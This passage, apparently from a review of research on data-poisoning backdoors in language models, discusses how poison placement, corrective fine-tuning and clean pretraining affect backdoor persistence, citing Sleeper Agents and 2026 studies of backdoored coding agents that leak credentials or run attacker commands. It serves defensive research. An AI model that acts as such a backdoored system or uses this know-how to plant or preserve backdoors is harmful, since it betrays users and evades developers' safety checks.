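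The experiments now appear impossible to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedule set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo and its fine-tuned versions. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the model among upcoming shutdowns. The company has also closed the fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027.

The model's age also limits how far the harmful-request results apply to newer commercial models. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data with harmful answers, OpenAI's checks detected the change and disabled the resulting models. GPT-3.5-turbo had no such check after fine-tuning. The checks did not stop every attack in their study, but they are a barrier that the number of poisoned samples does not measure. Researchers would now have to use open models, and vary the learning rate,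 LoRA rank and model size one at a time, to find out why GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poison than Llama.

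## Whether clean training afterwards removes the backdoor

When Souly and colleagues trained Llama on all the poison first and then on a long run of harmless samples, the backdoor almost disappeared. In the main experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, they mixed the clean data with the poison instead, and a hundredfold increase in clean data barely lowered ASR.

A likely reason is that a mixed dataset exposes the model to poison throughout training. With 50 poisoned samples scattered at random through 100,000, the average gap between them is about 2,000 samples, or some 60 weight updates. Each poisoned sample can restore what the model lost during the gap before it, and only about 2,000 clean samples follow the last one. The team did not measure ASR between poisoned samples, so this explanation is untested.

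### Poison at the start of fine-tuning

For the order tests, the team put the poisoned samples and their matching refusals together, either before or after all the harmless samples.

When the poisoned samples came first, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero after 100,000 harmless samples, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the chart's caption, the team equate those 100,000 samples with 32,000 training steps. At their stated batch size of 32, 100,000 samples would take 3,125 steps, so 32,000 may be a typo for 3,200.

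The harmless samples contained no refusals, but Llama had refused harmful questions before the fine-tuning began. The poisoned samples taught it an exception to that behavior. Because the exception was newer and less heavily trained than the refusals, many kinds of further training might remove it first. If so, the result depends on how thorough the original safety training was, which the team did not vary.

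### Poison at the end, and path dependence

When the block came last, the attack worked well with 100 or more poisoned samples but failed with 20. The team writes that this was surprising because 20 samples were enough at the start of fine-tuning. Since both orders use the same kinds and numbers of samples, they concluded that the harmless training makes a backdoor harder to plant afterwards but does not completely remove one the model has already learned from 20 samples.

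Souly and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning the outcome depends on the order of the training data as well as its contents. They hypothesise that harmless training shifts the model's weights to a state from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn, though they say they have no good explanation for the effect.

A second comparison supports the hypothesis. When the poisoned samples came last, the attack needed fewer of them in a training set of 1,000 than in one of 10,000, whereas in the mixed datasets the amount of clean data did not change the number needed.

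The evidence on early poison is less clear. The team write in the main text that 20 samples suffice at the start, but in the caption of a chart covering both dataset sizes they call early poison "mostly ineffective". Both statements could be true if 20 early samples left a weak backdoor and 20 late ones left none, but the team give no attack success rates for these runs. To save compute, they also tested fewer poison counts for the ordered datasets than for the mixed ones. If early poison mostly failed, the contrast that led them to suggest path dependence is weak. The comparison of 1,000 with 10,000 samples is more reliable because it involves only late poison.

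Poison spread evenly through the data worked best at both sizes. This may be because it affects more updates, as the team suspected in the Pythia experiments. In a single block, 20 poisoned samples and 20 refusals affect only about two updates, while the same poisoned samples scattered through 10,000 samples would affect about 20. The number of affected updates cannot explain a difference between early and late poison, because it is the same for both.

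Clarke and colleagues explain their own results by saying that clean examples help a model identify the trigger. That explanation fits less well here, because the refusals that provide a contrast with the poisoned examples were kept alongside them in every arrangement.

Poisoned samples placed late in training also failed to implant the backdoor when the learning rate fell steadily until the end. In a set of 10,000 samples, a final block of 100 poisoned samples and 100 refusals takes up the last 2% of training. If the rate falls to zero, it averages only about 1% of its starting value over that block, so the poison hardly changes the weights. An attacker who plants samples in a dataset usually cannot choose their position, and the team considers an even spread more plausible.

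### Simulated alignment

Besides adding harmless data, safety training shows the model the right response to requests that might draw out bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues imitated this with the German-switching backdoor, treating a German answer as the harmful behaviour. Their corrective examples were German questions with English answers, drawn from 2,000 previously unused question-and-answer pairs. They call this simulated alignment.

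Souly and colleagues took two backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo models, one trained on 90 poisoned samples and the other on 180, each in a set of 10,000. They fine-tuned both on up to 1,000 corrective examples, with the same settings as before. The attack success rate dropped sharply after 50 to 100 examples and stayed below 30% from about 100 onwards, but it did not reach zero.

Both models had already trained on more than 9,800 ordinary English pairs, which had not stopped the backdoor from forming. About 100 corrective examples had a far larger effect. They directly train against the unwanted behaviour, because a German question would normally get a German answer and the examples teach the model not to give one. The harmless samples in the Llama test did not directly train the model's response to harmful questions.

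Still, unlike the ordinary pairs, the corrective examples came after the poison and targeted German answers. The team reports no test in which 100 ordinary English pairs followed the poison, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

A developer could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would have to know which behaviour to train against. Complying with harmful requests is an obvious one. Few developers would think to train a model not to switch suddenly into German, and using this method to do so would make the model less useful to German speakers.

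The team ran a similar test on Pythia-6.9B, which they had poisoned during pretraining. Because Pythia had not learned to follow instructions, they first used LoRA to train some copies on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers. They then trained copies with and without this instruction training on the 2,000 corrective examples, in 250 updates. ASR fell almost to zero in both cases.

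Souly and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning may be effective against backdoors, but they are cautious about the GPT-3.5-turbo results. OpenAI's service probably used a method such as LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights, and a backdoor held in so few weights may be easier to remove.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test realistic safety training at large scale. Instead, they used at most 2,000 examples of one artificial correction, with no reinforcement learning, and did not try this on the backdoor that removes refusals. The obvious test would have been to train the backdoored Llama on further refusals without the trigger.

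### Continued clean pretraining

Ordinary text removed the German backdoor from Pythia much more slowly. The team resumed pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through Pythia's original run and added poison until ASR was close to 100%. They then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million sequences at 1,024 per batch, and ASR declined only gradually. The 2,000 corrective examples had brought it almost to zero, although the training settings differed too much for an exact comparison.

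The rate of decline also depended on how the team had distributed the poison. They compared three mixtures that differed in how often a poisoned batch occurred and how much of it was poison. All three produced a nearly perfect ASR straight after poisoning, so a high initial ASR is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will survive. In one mixture, ASR fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, the team drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

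In another run, the team inserted five fully poisoned batches after 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps, then completed the original schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before.

The poison had also lowered NTA, but NTA recovered quickly during clean training while ASR fell slowly. For a time, clean training therefore helped the attacker by making a working backdoor harder to detect.

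### What earlier studies found to persist

Two studies from 2024 had already tested whether backdoors survive safety training, with different results. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models further with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both stages included safety data.

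Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards:

- A trigger for gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts. This attack also survived when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions still worked, and was more effective in larger models.
- Planted preferences, such as for one brand of printer over another, also remained. This attack had no trigger.

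The fourth attack used a trigger to make models answer harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were not measurably more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers.

This pattern fits the results of simulated alignment. The safety data contained good responses to harmful requests, which directly countered the fourth attack, but probably little that countered gibberish after an odd string. Another possible explanation is that the safety training removed a backdoor that had never fully formed. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that their briefly trained models were not capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer.

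Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, found backdoors to be much more persistent. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, and both survived standard safety training. That training included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering.

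Differences between the settings could explain the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on what Zhang and colleagues describe as large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have such access. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo models were trained on at most 180 poisoned samples. The two studies do agree in part, since Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective defence Hubinger and colleagues tried, especially on smaller models.

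### Later tests of persistence

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own three-word trigger. They then trained copies of the model for 20 steps, or about 20,000 text samples. Training on clean text alone, the kind of control that the simulated-alignment tests lacked, left the backdoors intact. When about 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, that trigger's backdoor disappeared.

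Twenty steps is far fewer than the thousands in the Llama order test, so the two results are compatible. Ordinary clean data may eventually erase a backdoor, but data that targets it works far sooner. The targeted samples here contained the trigger, which a real developer would not know. However, Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. For example, removing the German-switching backdoor also disabled a French one, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly remained when other types were removed.

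Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, came closer to a developer's real training process. Xander Davies, a core contributor to the 2025 study, co-wrote the paper. The researchers started with three coding models that had a backdoor that made them send secret credentials to an attacker when the code contained a certain comment. They then gave each model 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning on software tasks, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing bugs.

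| Model size | ASR before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so the one-point changes in the last column are not meaningful. A rate of 7% is still serious for an agent that might encounter the trigger many times. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the model before its release can make a backdoor much harder to remove, but someone who only plants training samples does not have that control.

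Clean training can also leave a backdoor almost intact. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set, roughly 500,000 documents, so that an agent would run an attacker's command when a certain word appeared in a file path. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

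The final rate was only 13.1% for a model with 600 million parameters, which agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' finding that larger models retain backdoors better. The results of Zhan and colleagues show no such trend. The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. When they showed example conversations instead of stating the rule in ordinary prose, the rate for the largest model was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The poisoned samples in the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo experiments were all example responses, the type that survived less well here.

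Traces of a backdoor can remain after it stops working. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor in copies of Qwen3-8B that already had a hidden one, then trained the models to ignore the known trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the hidden ones, and the training removed almost all the rest. But the internal activity of one cleaned model still showed signs that it detected the original trigger, although it now responded normally.
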